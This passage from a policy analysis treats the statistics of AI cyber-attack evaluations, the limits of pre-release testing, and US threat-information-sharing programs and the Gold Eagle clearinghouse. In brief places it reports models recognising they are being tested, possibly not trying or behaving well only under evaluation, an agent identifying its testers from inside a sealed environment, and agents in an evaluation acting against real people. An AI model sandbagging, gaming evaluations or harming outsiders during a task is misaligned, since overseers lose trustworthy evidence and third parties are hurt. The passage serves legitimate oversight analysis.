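Three successes in ten attempts suggest a success rate of 30%, but chance plays a large part in so few attempts. Statisticians express this with a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments. One common method for small samples, Wilson's, starts from the observed rate *p*, the number of runs *n*, and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The ends of the interval are

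(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 10, this gives 0.356 ± 0.248, or about 11% to 60%. Mythos Preview's result in April was therefore consistent with a model that completes the attack one time in nine and with one that does so more often than not. The same calculation for the other results gives these ranges:

| Model | Range | Full completions | 95% interval |
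|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

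The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap. Two equally good versions could still differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The newer version was probably better, since it also solved Cooling Tower, but the scores on The Last Ones alone do not establish that.

A score of zero is the most likely to mislead. A model with a true success rate of 10% has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of failing ten runs in a row, so a rule that cleared any model with no successes in ten runs would clear this one about a third of the time. An attacker who got the model could keep trying, and would have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 30 attempts. In a real network the failed attempts might set off alarms, but an attacker can also try many different networks.

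Raising the threshold does not remove the problem. If officials blocked any model that succeeded in at least five of ten runs, they would block a model with a true success rate of 30% about 15% of the time and clear a model with a true rate of 60% about 17% of the time. If a developer submitted three nearly identical versions of the model with the 10% rate, there would also be a 72% chance that at least one would score zero. A law with a pass mark would therefore need a rule about how many times a developer can submit a model.

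Repeating a test makes it less likely to miss a dangerous model. It takes 29 runs to cut the chance of missing a model with a 10% success rate to below 5%, and 299 runs for a model with a 1% rate. At GPT-6.2 Astra's typical cost on Zero Energy, 29 runs would cost less than $5,000, which is trivial compared with a leading developer's budget. Checking the runs would be harder than paying for them. A typical run used 73 million tokens, so reviewers would have about two billion tokens to check for cheating and faults in the set-up. AISI has released a tool that stops testing once a result is precise enough, which should save some of this work.

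Even 299 runs would only measure how often the model defeats one network. The interval accounts for random variation between runs, but not for the chance that the testers picked a network that is unusually easy or hard for the model.

### What a test before release can miss

A test measures a model together with its scaffold and token budget, and both can improve after release. When AISI let agents use more compute, the agents solved harder tasks, and the field's apparent rate of progress changed. AISI expected Mythos Preview to do even better with more than 100 million tokens. A user with a larger budget or a better scaffold could therefore get more out of the same model than the government did.

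Developers also keep training a model after testers have seen it, as the two versions of Mythos Preview show. Under a law with a fixed testing period, such as the 21 days in Warner's bill, it would matter greatly whether the developer had to submit the final version. Early access gives testers more time but makes them more likely to examine a weaker model than the one released. They could repeat the main tests on the final version, though the bill does not expressly require it.

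A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes the model's abilities and risks, reported more signs that the model knew when someone was evaluating it. Testers can't easily hide what they are doing. In April, AISI put a software agent in a sealed environment on its research platform, and the agent identified AISI by name despite the initial countermeasures.

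Test awareness is a bigger problem for a finding of safety than for a finding of danger. A model that breaks into Zero Energy has shown that it can, whether or not it knew the network was fake. If a model fails, testers have to consider that it may not have tried. Good behavior in a test is weaker evidence still, because a model could follow its instructions there and ignore them elsewhere.

The tests can cause harm. In August AISI disclosed that agents in a cyber evaluation had taken action against real people and organizations. AISI had run seven models 122 times with open internet access, because a human attacker would have it. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work around October 1, with tighter control of internet access and live monitoring. These controls make another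 accident less likely, but they may also deny the models something a real attacker would use. A similar pause in the United States would delay releases if the law required approval, and would allow untested models to be released if the law required only a waiting period.

Finally, these tests score hacking ability but do not estimate harm. The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy is better protected, but Zorz lists several ways it was easier than a real target. Nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack. The testers had turned off one of Windows' main protections for passwords because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked recent patches. A mistake in a router's settings also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

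The test could also understate the danger. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a skilled human, and it thought a person steering the agent, a bigger budget or a better scaffold could improve the results. Nobody knows whether the test overstates or understates the danger overall. The harm also depends on who gets the model, so an official would need to judge the developer's release plan along with the score.

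### The government's capacity to test

CAISI has a staff of about 30 and a budget of $10 million a year, about one eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. The center hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has run the center since. The center has also stopped publishing its reports on how models perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

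The number of models is growing faster than this office. Between April and December, AISI alone published results for four successive OpenAI models: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. If each of the five developers with CAISI agreements released four important models a year, the center would have 20 to test, with $500,000 for each if it did nothing else. Under a 21-day rule, the testing periods would add up to 420 days a year, so the center would often have to test more than one model at a time. It would also have to examine Chinese models. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons also requires different experts from testing whether it can hack.

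Classified expertise is a separate problem, because most people who have it work at the NSA. CAISI's published work on Kimi K3 relied on a small set of public and private tests. In Britain, intelligence specialists and AI testers seem to work together more closely. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the British signals intelligence agency, helped review the design of Zero Energy, and AISI published the results.

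Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report in The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. The three make up about a tenth of CAISI's staff. Critics told the Associated Press that the administration might alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought the move could bring the center more attention and money. Both could be right, and outsiders would have trouble noticing if findings changed because the center no longer publishes its reports.

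In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Obernolte that would write CAISI into law and authorize its funding, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. The federation acknowledges that another assessor would add time and cost, but using these research centers is probably the quickest way to get more cleared experts, since CAISI would otherwise have to hire them one by one.

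### Catching large jumps

A test too crude to certify a model as safe can still reveal a large jump in ability. GPT-6.2 Astra defeated Zero Energy in 12 runs out of 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Luck is not a plausible explanation, because a model that succeeded half the time would have only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of succeeding in all 12 runs. The gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview in Anthropic's Firefox experiment was just as clear. An official who saw either result before release would have had good reason to ask for a delay, even without knowing the exact success rate or the likely damage.

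But testers can detect a jump only if they have a test of the right difficulty. By May, Mythos Preview had solved the six longest tasks in AISI's older set on every attempt, so those tasks could no longer measure how much better a later model was. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index as saying that tests meant to last for years are "saturated in months". In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from eight months in its estimate the previous November. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend. To detect the next jump, a government would have to pay for harder ranges before it had a model that required testing on them.

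Gradual progress is easier to miss. If officials compared each model only with the one before it, a series of small gains could add up to a dangerous ability without causing alarm. They could avoid this by comparing models with a fixed reference, such as Mythos Preview's results in April. That would also help with open-weight models. AISI found that these trailed the leading closed models by 6 to 10 months in 2025, and by July 2026 it put the gap for two recent ones at 4 to 7 months. Kimi K3's single success on The Last Ones came about three months after Mythos Preview's first. Officials would have stopped Kimi K3 if their threshold for blocking a release was one success in ten runs, but not if it was two. With so few runs, they would have done better to repeat the test before Moonshot published the weights.

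## How existing cybersecurity information sharing works, and its record

A test can show that a model finds and exploits software flaws, but someone still has to warn the people who run that software. American companies and federal agencies had programs for sharing such warnings long before AI companies took part. The White House draft of May 8 would have relied on those programs, so their record gives some idea of what the draft could have achieved.

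### What companies and agencies share

If criminals break into a hospital's network, the hospital can tell others which internet address the attack came from, or send them a digital fingerprint of the malicious file. Security staff call these traces indicators, and other hospitals can set their firewalls to block them. The hospital can also describe the attackers' methods, such as sending staff a fake invoice to steal a password, then using the password to reach the backups. If the attackers exploited a flaw in a program, the hospital can report the vulnerability. It can also share a defensive measure, such as a rule that makes security software recognize the malicious file.

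An attacker can switch to a new internet address in minutes, so an address is worth sharing only if it reaches others quickly. Attackers change their methods more slowly because they have to learn new ones. Information about a vulnerability is useful to both attackers and defenders until users install a patch, so it is the riskiest kind to share widely. The 2015 sharing law uses the term "cyber threat indicator" for traces such as addresses, for methods and for vulnerabilities, so its protections cover all three.

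### What the 2015 sharing law does

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in December 2015. Lawyers often call it "CISA 2015", but the law is separate from the agency called CISA. Before the law passed, a company that reported a vulnerability in its systems risked revealing secrets to competitors, attracting antitrust investigators or giving its shareholders a reason to sue, according to *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security.

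The law's text, in the U.S. Code's *Chapter 6—Cybersecurity* (2024), requires courts to dismiss any lawsuit against a private company for sharing or receiving indicators and defensive measures under its terms. A company that shares with the federal government generally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's channel to get this protection. The protection covers only the sharing, so patients could still sue a hospital that lost their records through poor security. The law also creates no duty for a company to act on a warning it receives.

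The antitrust exemption lets competing companies exchange indicators and help each other investigate or stop an attack. Two banks could share information about a fraud campaign, but the law does not permit them to discuss prices, customer lists or future business plans.

Regulators may not use shared data to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement cases, but they may use it to help write cybersecurity rules. If a bank reported a new method of attack, its regulator could propose a rule requiring all banks to defend against it, but could not penalize the bank based on the report. The limits on law enforcement are looser, and the government may use the data to respond to a specific threat of death or serious economic harm and to prosecute crimes such as identity theft and espionage.

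Agencies must also withhold shared indicators from people who request them under federal or state public records laws. Companies would share much less if a journalist or competitor could obtain their reports this way. The exemption makes it hard for outsiders to judge the quality of what companies and agencies exchange, so most of the public evidence comes from government auditors.

Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that is not directly related to a threat. An email address that sent malicious files could stay in, for example, because it is part of the threat. The company can review the data and remove what it knows to be personal, or use software that does this. In 2015 critics worried that companies would hand the government large amounts of private data. The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the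 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) found no known harm to Americans' privacy or civil liberties from the law in 2023 and 2024, but at Homeland Security that finding rests largely on what the agency's own officials told the auditors.

Sharing is voluntary. Under the U.S. Code section *Construction and preemption*, the law does not allow an agency to demand information, make a contract depend on sharing it, or withhold threat indicators from a company because it contributes none.

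### Lapses and extensions

The law is in force in early December 2026, but it will expire on December 11 unless Congress extends it again. A stopgap spending bill moved the end date from September 30 to December 11 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). Trump signed the bill on September 2 (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026).

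Congress originally authorized CISA 2015 for ten years, through September 30, 2025. *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes two lapses since then. The first lasted six weeks, until Congress revived the law on November 12 in the bill that ended a government shutdown. That extension expired on January 30, 2026, and the law lapsed again for several days, until Trump signed a renewal on February 3 that runs through September.

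The law continues to protect companies for information they shared before a lapse. The February renewal also applied retroactively to the first expiry, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. Companies that kept sharing during the gaps were therefore protected in the end, but their lawyers could not have counted on that at the time.

Most of industry wants a long renewal. DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) reported in November that banks, utilities and other industries were asking for one through 2035. The main obstacle is Rand Paul of Kentucky, the Republican chairman of the Senate Homeland Security Committee. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains that he insists a long-term renewal include a provision on speech. The CNAS article says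 he has also tried to remove the protection against lawsuits.

### The channels

Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), which the Department of Homeland Security launched in 2016 and CISA now runs, passes indicators from one computer to another. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) describes how it works. A participant signs an agreement, sets up a server and connects it to its own security equipment. CISA's server sends new indicators as they arrive, and the participant's equipment can use them to block a malicious website without anyone having to read a report. CISA removes the contributor's name unless the contributor agrees to reveal it. AIS is fast and free to join, but indicators often arrive with little explanation.

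An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) pools threat data for one industry, such as finance, electricity or health care. Its analysts can ask a member what happened, then tell other members what to look for without identifying the victim. According to the Congressional Research Service, a group of companies can also share information among themselves and let their industry's organization submit it to the government. ISACs existed before the 2015 law, but CNAS credits the law's protections with helping them grow.

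The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which CISA set up in 2021, brings security staff from large technology companies together with officials to plan for and respond to major threats. It suits problems that need discussion, such as a newly discovered flaw in software that thousands of organizations use. CISA also distributes written bulletins and machine-readable files through it. Its value is hard to measure because counts of shared indicators don't include useful conversations between analysts.

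### What the audits of Automated Indicator Sharing found

AIS has the best-documented record of the three, because the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general has reviewed it repeatedly. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives the yearly totals:

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
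|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | — |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

The total number of AIS participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 105 in 2024, a drop of 65%. Even the peak was low for a country with thousands of banks and hospitals, although some participants are ISACs that can pass the data on to their members. AIS costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each 2024 participant.

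The number of indicators depends heavily on a few contributors. It fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, mostly because one federal agency that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped sharing. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the agency had unspecified security concerns. The recovery in 2024 came from one private cybersecurity platform that joined in March and forwarded data from its customers. The platform supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal collection.

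Those percentages come to about 4.4 million indicators in each collection, so the inspector general's total probably includes the same ones twice. Without this company's indicators, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million, not far above the previous year's.

While the program was still growing, the DHS Office of Inspector General (2020, 2022) concluded that CISA had made limited progress in improving the quality of the information it shared. Most indicators lacked the context people needed to act on them, according to Defense One (2022). The auditors blamed the system's limited functions, too few staff and outside factors. A company that receives an internet address with no explanation and blocks it could cut off its own customers, because hundreds of legitimate websites may use the same address.

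CISA officials later told the auditors that participants' bigger complaint was not the volume of data but the difficulty of finding what was relevant to their industry. AIS has no separate collections for banks, hospitals or power companies. Some security devices can hold only a limited number of indicators, so their owners have to choose among them. CISA has since added a score that helps participants decide which indicators to use.

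The inspector general attributed much of the decline in participation to poor outreach, according to FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. Poor outreach could explain why few new organizations joined, but it is a weaker explanation for why the number of non-federal participants fell from 252 to 129 in 2021, since the organizations that left already knew about the service. Some may have stopped using it earlier, but many presumably decided it was not worth the trouble. CISA officials also said that many security products did not support the latest data format and that agencies lacked money and staff for sharing.

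Private participants who spoke to the auditors in 2025 said AIS was useful for protecting their systems. But the auditors had asked 135 participants for their views, and only 10 replied, none of them federal agencies. Those who replied probably like AIS more than most participants do, since they still use it and took the time to answer.

Through a separate service, CISA also shared 2,315 classified indicators and defensive measures with a small number of infrastructure companies in 2023. It ended the service that December after concluding that the results did not justify the cost. In 2024 it shared no classified indicators, although nearly 2,000 people in the private sector held active security clearances for information sharing.

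The government complied with the law throughout this period. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that all seven responsible agencies had written the policies the law required, and the inspector general reached a similar conclusion about CISA in 2025. Those requirements concern procedures, classification and privacy, so an agency can meet them even if few organizations want its service.

### Why finance seems to do better

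Finance is the industry where sharing most plausibly works well. No published count allows a direct comparison with AIS, but banks have an arrangement that avoids several of its problems. According to the intelligence community's inspector general, a Treasury office collects intelligence on threats to financial companies, removes the classified details, has Treasury's intelligence staff check the result and sends it to the industry. Banks therefore receive information that someone has already selected and explained, which AIS participants said they lacked. Treasury did not use AIS to receive indicators in 2023 or 2024.

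Banks also have unusually strong reasons to warn each other. They use similar systems, so a criminal who succeeds at one bank is likely to try another. They send each other payments all day, so a failure at one can cause losses at others. Their security staff deal with the same people for years through the industry's ISAC, so a bank that shares a useful warning can reasonably expect one in return.

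Good sharing within an industry may not help anyone outside it. In May 2000, a financial information-sharing organization learned of the ILOVEYOU virus hours before the government did, but did not directly alert the relevant agencies. The virus spread to an estimated 10% of the world's internet-connected devices. CNAS uses the case to show how legal risk discouraged companies from sharing. The organization may also have put its own members first because it existed to serve them.

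### Legal risk or poor value

Supporters and critics of the 2015 law disagree about why sharing with the government has been disappointing. Supporters emphasize legal risk, and CNAS quotes a congressional staffer's estimate that letting the law expire might reduce the flow of threat information by 80 to 90%. Michael Daniel, one of the article's three authors, runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies share intelligence, so he knows the subject well and has an interest in the outcome. The article attributes the problems with AIS to that program's design and argues that critics have wrongly used them against the whole law.

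The Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, calls the legal obstacles a myth. It points out that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have long said that properly designed exchanges of technical threat data do not violate antitrust law. It argues that companies stay away because government-run channels fail to deliver timely information they can use. It opposes renewing the law and would rather have AI developers give their tools directly to network defenders.

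The critics are more convincing about AIS. The law's protections did not change between 2016 and 2024, so they cannot easily explain why participation tripled and then collapsed. Most of the drop in indicators was caused by the departure of one government agency, which had little reason to fear a shareholder lawsuit. Other federal agencies were also reluctant to share. Some told CISA that they did not want to spend staff time preparing data for outsiders, or that they had nothing new to offer.

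But the Internet Governance Project overstates its case about the law itself. A policy statement from two federal agencies does not stop a competitor or a state attorney general from bringing an antitrust case, and antitrust is only one of the risks. Much sharing also happens through ISACs and private agreements, which the same law protects but the AIS figures do not cover. A company's lawyers may insist on legal protection before letting it join any of these arrangements, though that protection does not ensure that the company will contribute much.

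The 2025 lapse could have settled part of the dispute, because the legal protection disappeared while the channels for sharing stayed much the same. If legal risk were the main barrier, sharing should have fallen sharply in October and recovered in November. The public evidence is mostly anecdotal. Cybersecurity Dive reported fears that the government was receiving less information. In *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (Alger, 2026), Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs says that some organizations paused their sharing programs entirely until the protections returned. This suggests that legal risk matters to at least some companies, but it doesn't show how many. A pause of a few weeks also wouldn't show what companies would do if the protections disappeared permanently.

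### Who pays and who benefits

Even a company with no legal worries may have little reason to contribute. Someone has to investigate the attack, write it up, remove personal data and get the lawyers' approval. The company may worry that customers will learn of the attack, or that the attackers will see the report and change their methods. It already knows what happened, so its report mostly benefits others, who can use the warning whether or not they have contributed one themselves.

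Suppose a useful report costs its author *c* and is worth *b* to each of the other *n* − 1 participants. Sharing benefits the group as a whole if

(*n* − 1)*b* > *c*.

With 105 participants, a report that costs $2,000 to write and is worth $100 to each of the others would produce $10,400 in benefits. But its author would be $2,000 worse off, and would do better to free ride by reading other participants' reports and writing none. If every participant reasoned this way, no one would write reports.

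Private groups can discourage free riding by excluding members who do not contribute. The Cyber Threat Alliance, for example, requires its members to share intelligence. The 2015 law does not give federal agencies the power to exclude non-contributors. This helps organizations such as small hospitals, which may need the warnings even when they have nothing to report, but it leaves the government relying on organizations to contribute voluntarily.

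A voluntary scheme of this kind is therefore likely to have many more readers than contributors. Most of its data is likely to come from organizations that can share with little effort, and the total is likely to swing widely when one of them joins or leaves. AIS fits this pattern well. The company that supplied most of its indicators in 2024 already collected them from its customers, so forwarding each one took almost no extra effort. Participants are also likely to prefer sharing information that is easy to provide and harmless to them, such as a list of internet addresses, over a detailed account of how someone got into their network.

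Organizations have stronger incentives to share some kinds of information. A bank that finds a flaw in software it uses has good reason to tell the maintainers, because it needs the patch too. It has less reason to tell other users before the patch is ready, since a leak would put the bank at risk. Security companies may publish research on attacks because it attracts customers. In a small group whose members face the same attackers, a contributor can expect to receive useful information in return, which may be another reason sharing seems to work better in finance.

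Sharing under the 2015 law is voluntary, but in 2022 Congress passed a separate law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report certain cyberattacks and ransom payments to the government. The Congressional Research Service suggests that lawmakers could also consider requiring some companies, such as security firms and cloud providers, to share threat data under the 2015 law. A requirement would address free riding, but it would not make the data more useful. Companies could comply by sending large numbers of unexplained indicators, and CISA would need more analysts to turn them into warnings that people could act on.

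## What extending information sharing to AI companies would add

Congress and CISA built the existing programs around organizations that suffer attacks, such as banks and hospitals. AI companies suffer attacks too, but their models also find flaws in other people's software, and their servers record what customers ask the models to do. Extending the programs to AI companies would add these new kinds of information, though the 2015 sharing law covers some kinds better than others.

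### What an AI company knows

Vulnerabilities in other people's software are the simplest case. If Mythos Preview finds a flaw in a web browser, Anthropic can tell the browser's maker, the government or both. The 2015 law covers information about vulnerabilities, whether a person or a model found them. Patches also seem to qualify for protection, since the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) lists fixes among the "defensive measures" that companies may share.

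The law covers only part of what a developer learns about misuse by its customers. A developer may see a customer ask its model to scan a stranger's network or write malicious code, sometimes before the victim notices. In 2025, for example, Anthropic caught state-backed Chinese hackers using its Claude model for espionage. The law covers a hacker's internet addresses and methods because they are ordinary threat indicators. It would not cover a report that a customer had tried to design a pathogen, because that doesn't threaten a computer. The law also requires companies to remove unrelated personal information, which is harder to do with a long conversation than with a list of addresses.

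The 2015 law's coverage is least certain for attacks on the models themselves. A thief who breaks into a developer's servers to copy a model's weights commits an ordinary cyberattack, and the law covers reports of it. A jailbreak is harder to classify, because the attacker only types a request and the resulting harm may have nothing to do with computers. Distillation is harder still. A competitor opens accounts, often under false names, to collect the answers it needs to copy the model, and the law's definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. A developer could argue that thousands of fake accounts amount to more than that, but it could not be sure a court would agree. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* concludes that the law does not cover the security risks AI companies now face.

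### The playbook and the AI-ISAC

The government started trying to bring AI companies into its information-sharing programs before Mythos Preview existed. In January 2025, CISA (2025) published a playbook of voluntary procedures for sharing information about AI security. Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed to it. According to Axios' *Feds debut new plan for reporting AI security threats*, it includes checklists for reporting ongoing attacks and new vulnerabilities. The playbook deals mainly with threats to AI systems, such as attackers tricking a model into revealing confidential data, rather than with flaws that models find in other software.

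Much of the playbook came out of two exercises in 2024, one of which simulated an AI security incident in the financial sector. A Cisco director told Axios that the exercises let companies look others "in the eye" and judge how they would use the companies' information. This trust is easy to lose when people leave. CISA's director and other top officials left within a week of the playbook's publication. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reports that the agency later lost staff and froze many of its partnerships. The Department of Homeland Security also ended a council in which infrastructure companies could discuss incidents with officials under legal protection. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* notes that the replacement council lacks that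 protection.

In July 2025 Trump's AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC, which would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry. Cybersecurity Dive reported that AI companies would probably use it to share information about threats, including vulnerabilities in their models, and to brief the government, which could then warn other businesses. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said a draft memo was moving through the agencies and there was no timeline. Officials also worried about duplicating private groups, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). By early December, more than 16 months after the plan, there was still no public sign of a launch.

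At least one AI company has started working with an existing ISAC. In September, the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced a pilot with OpenAI and the ISAC that serves state and local governments. The pilot's stated purpose is to explore how AI can improve those governments' defenses, so it is more a way to get AI tools to defenders than an exchange of threat data.

### The clearinghouse

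Work on the clearinghouse moved much faster than work on the AI-ISAC, probably because the president set a deadline. His June 2 order gave the Treasury Department 30 days to form the clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director. The White House (2026) announced its launch, under the name Gold Eagle, 12 days late on July 14.

The order requires the clearinghouse to coordinate searches for flaws, so that participants do not all scan the same code, and to confirm what they find. It must also set priorities for repairs and help distribute patches. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) identifies three groups the clearinghouse would need: companies that use AI models to test software, software makers that write patches, and infrastructure operators that install them.

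The government has not published a list of members, so it is hard to judge how much of the AI industry has joined. Cybersecurity Dive reported in July that Anthropic said it would take part. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said the members included developers of open-source AI models but did not name them, according to Carrier Management. Open-source software groups also take part.

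The results are just as hard to judge. The White House said at the launch that the clearinghouse had begun to receive and prioritize vulnerabilities, but gave no numbers. There appears to be no public count of the flaws it has confirmed or helped to fix. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has long worked on how researchers report flaws, told Cybersecurity Dive that the government should record a baseline, or nobody would know whether the clearinghouse had helped.

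The choice of the Treasury to lead it is also controversial. The department knows the big banks, some of which were early users of Mythos Preview, but it has little experience coordinating software repairs. Moussouris pointed out that researchers and software makers have trusted the coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University for decades and have working relationships with CISA. Alex Stamos, the chief security officer of Corridor, a firm that secures AI-written code, would rather restore CISA's staff and relationships than create another body.

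Stamos also thinks private companies are already doing the job well. The Linux Foundation runs the Akrites program with support from Anthropic, Microsoft and others. The security company Chainguard started Athena with partners including Cisco and JPMorganChase, and IBM and Red Hat launched Lightwell. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) also favors decentralized disclosure over a government clearinghouse, and cites Anthropic's April program as an example.

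The best argument for a government role is that officials know things these companies do not. Intelligence agencies may know which power networks a foreign government is trying to enter, and they can tell operators to fix those systems first. The private programs cannot easily do this. But giving such warnings requires a small, well-informed office, and would not justify sending every AI-found flaw through the Treasury.

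### The path of a vulnerability

If an AI model finds a serious flaw in a free program that handles network connections for hospitals, banks and water utilities, whoever ran the model can report it through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), an online platform open to anyone. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute operates VINCE in partnership with the government. Most people who find flaws will still go directly to the software's maintainers. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, expects them to use VINCE mainly when a flaw needs national coordination.

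The platform then uses automation and AI to sort and rank the reports before passing them to analysts at the institute's coordination center, who must confirm that the flaws are real. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that the center lacked the money for enough analysts, and the outlet warned that reports could wait for weeks or months. By early June, according to Insurance Journal, Mythos Preview alone had found 6,202 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in open-source software. If each analyst could confirm three a day, a team of ten would need about 207 working days, or ten months, to confirm them all.

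Lorenc thinks the worry about confirmation is somewhat out of date, because companies have become much better at separating real flaws from a model's mistakes. If so, the analysts could trust more of the reports. They would still have to find out who else uses the faulty code, since commercial products often contain free software their buyers do not know about.

The flaw also needs an entry in the CVE catalog, the worldwide numbered list of known vulnerabilities. Security teams use these numbers to work out which machines need a patch. In May, American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'* reported that AI tools were flooding the catalog with new flaws and sharply lowering the quality of its data. An operator could therefore miss the warning about a vulnerable machine.

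Next, the maintainers have to write a patch. Many are volunteers, who say that AI-generated reports have overwhelmed them. In The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, a White House official said that a team of industry and government engineers would help prioritize and fix flaws. The same models that find flaws can also draft patches, but a maintainer has to check that a patch works and does not break anything else. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the clearinghouse coordinates this work and cannot order a company to fix a flaw. Mayer Brown's lawyers could not tell whether software makers and operators would commit to writing or installing patches.

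Finally, the hospitals, banks and utilities have to install the patch. In June CISA told civilian federal agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws in as little as three days, according to ABA Banking Journal's *With AI threats, CISA offers agencies guidelines for patching software vulnerabilities* (2026). The deadline does not apply to private operators, and some could not meet it because they run specialized industrial equipment that is hard to patch. A water utility might instead disconnect the equipment from the internet or restrict who can reach it, if someone explains the danger clearly enough.

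These steps take time, and attackers may exploit a flaw before they are finished. The security firm Mandiant said in March that patches lagged behind exploits by an average of seven days, Cybersecurity Dive reported. If operators then took three days to install a patch, attackers would have had ten days to use the flaw. That average presumably covers flaws that attackers exploited, which are worse than typical ones, and it predates Mythos Preview. But hackers can now use AI to write an exploit within minutes of learning about a flaw, so the gap is unlikely to have closed unless patching has become much faster.

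For most known flaws, then, defense depends more on how fast people can fix them than on how fast models can find them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws it had found, though many of the reports were new at the time. The June total of 6,202 came without a count of fixes, so the maintainers' progress by then is unclear. At a conference in August, Andersen, by then CISA's acting director, called for "ruthless prioritization", which suggests he did not expect them to fix everything. Finding flaws still matters when attackers discover them first, because defenders cannot patch a flaw they don't know about.

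AI companies could make the delays worse if they sent the clearinghouse many more reports without adding people to deal with them. The clearinghouse would do more good by removing duplicates, picking out the most dangerous flaws and helping maintainers with repairs. It also needs to protect what it stores, because a database of unpatched flaws in widely used software would be extremely valuable to a hostile government. Moussouris warned that hackers could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place". Administration officials said in July that they were still building a system to distribute the information without leaks.

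Companies also want to know that the law protects them when they report. A White House official told The Record that the clearinghouse would be "fundamentally challenged" without the 2015 law, which will expire on December 11 unless Congress acts. Even while the law is in force, Wiley's lawyers advise participants to check whether it covers everything they do through the clearinghouse. Protection for sharing with the government generally depends on using the Department of Homeland Security's channel, but the Treasury houses the clearinghouse and a university runs its reporting platform. Shane Barney, a former federal security official, said companies might hesitate to report flaws without clearer protection (GovCIO Media & Research, *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*). They have the most reason to hesitate when a flaw has no fix yet.

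### Antitrust law and the copying of models

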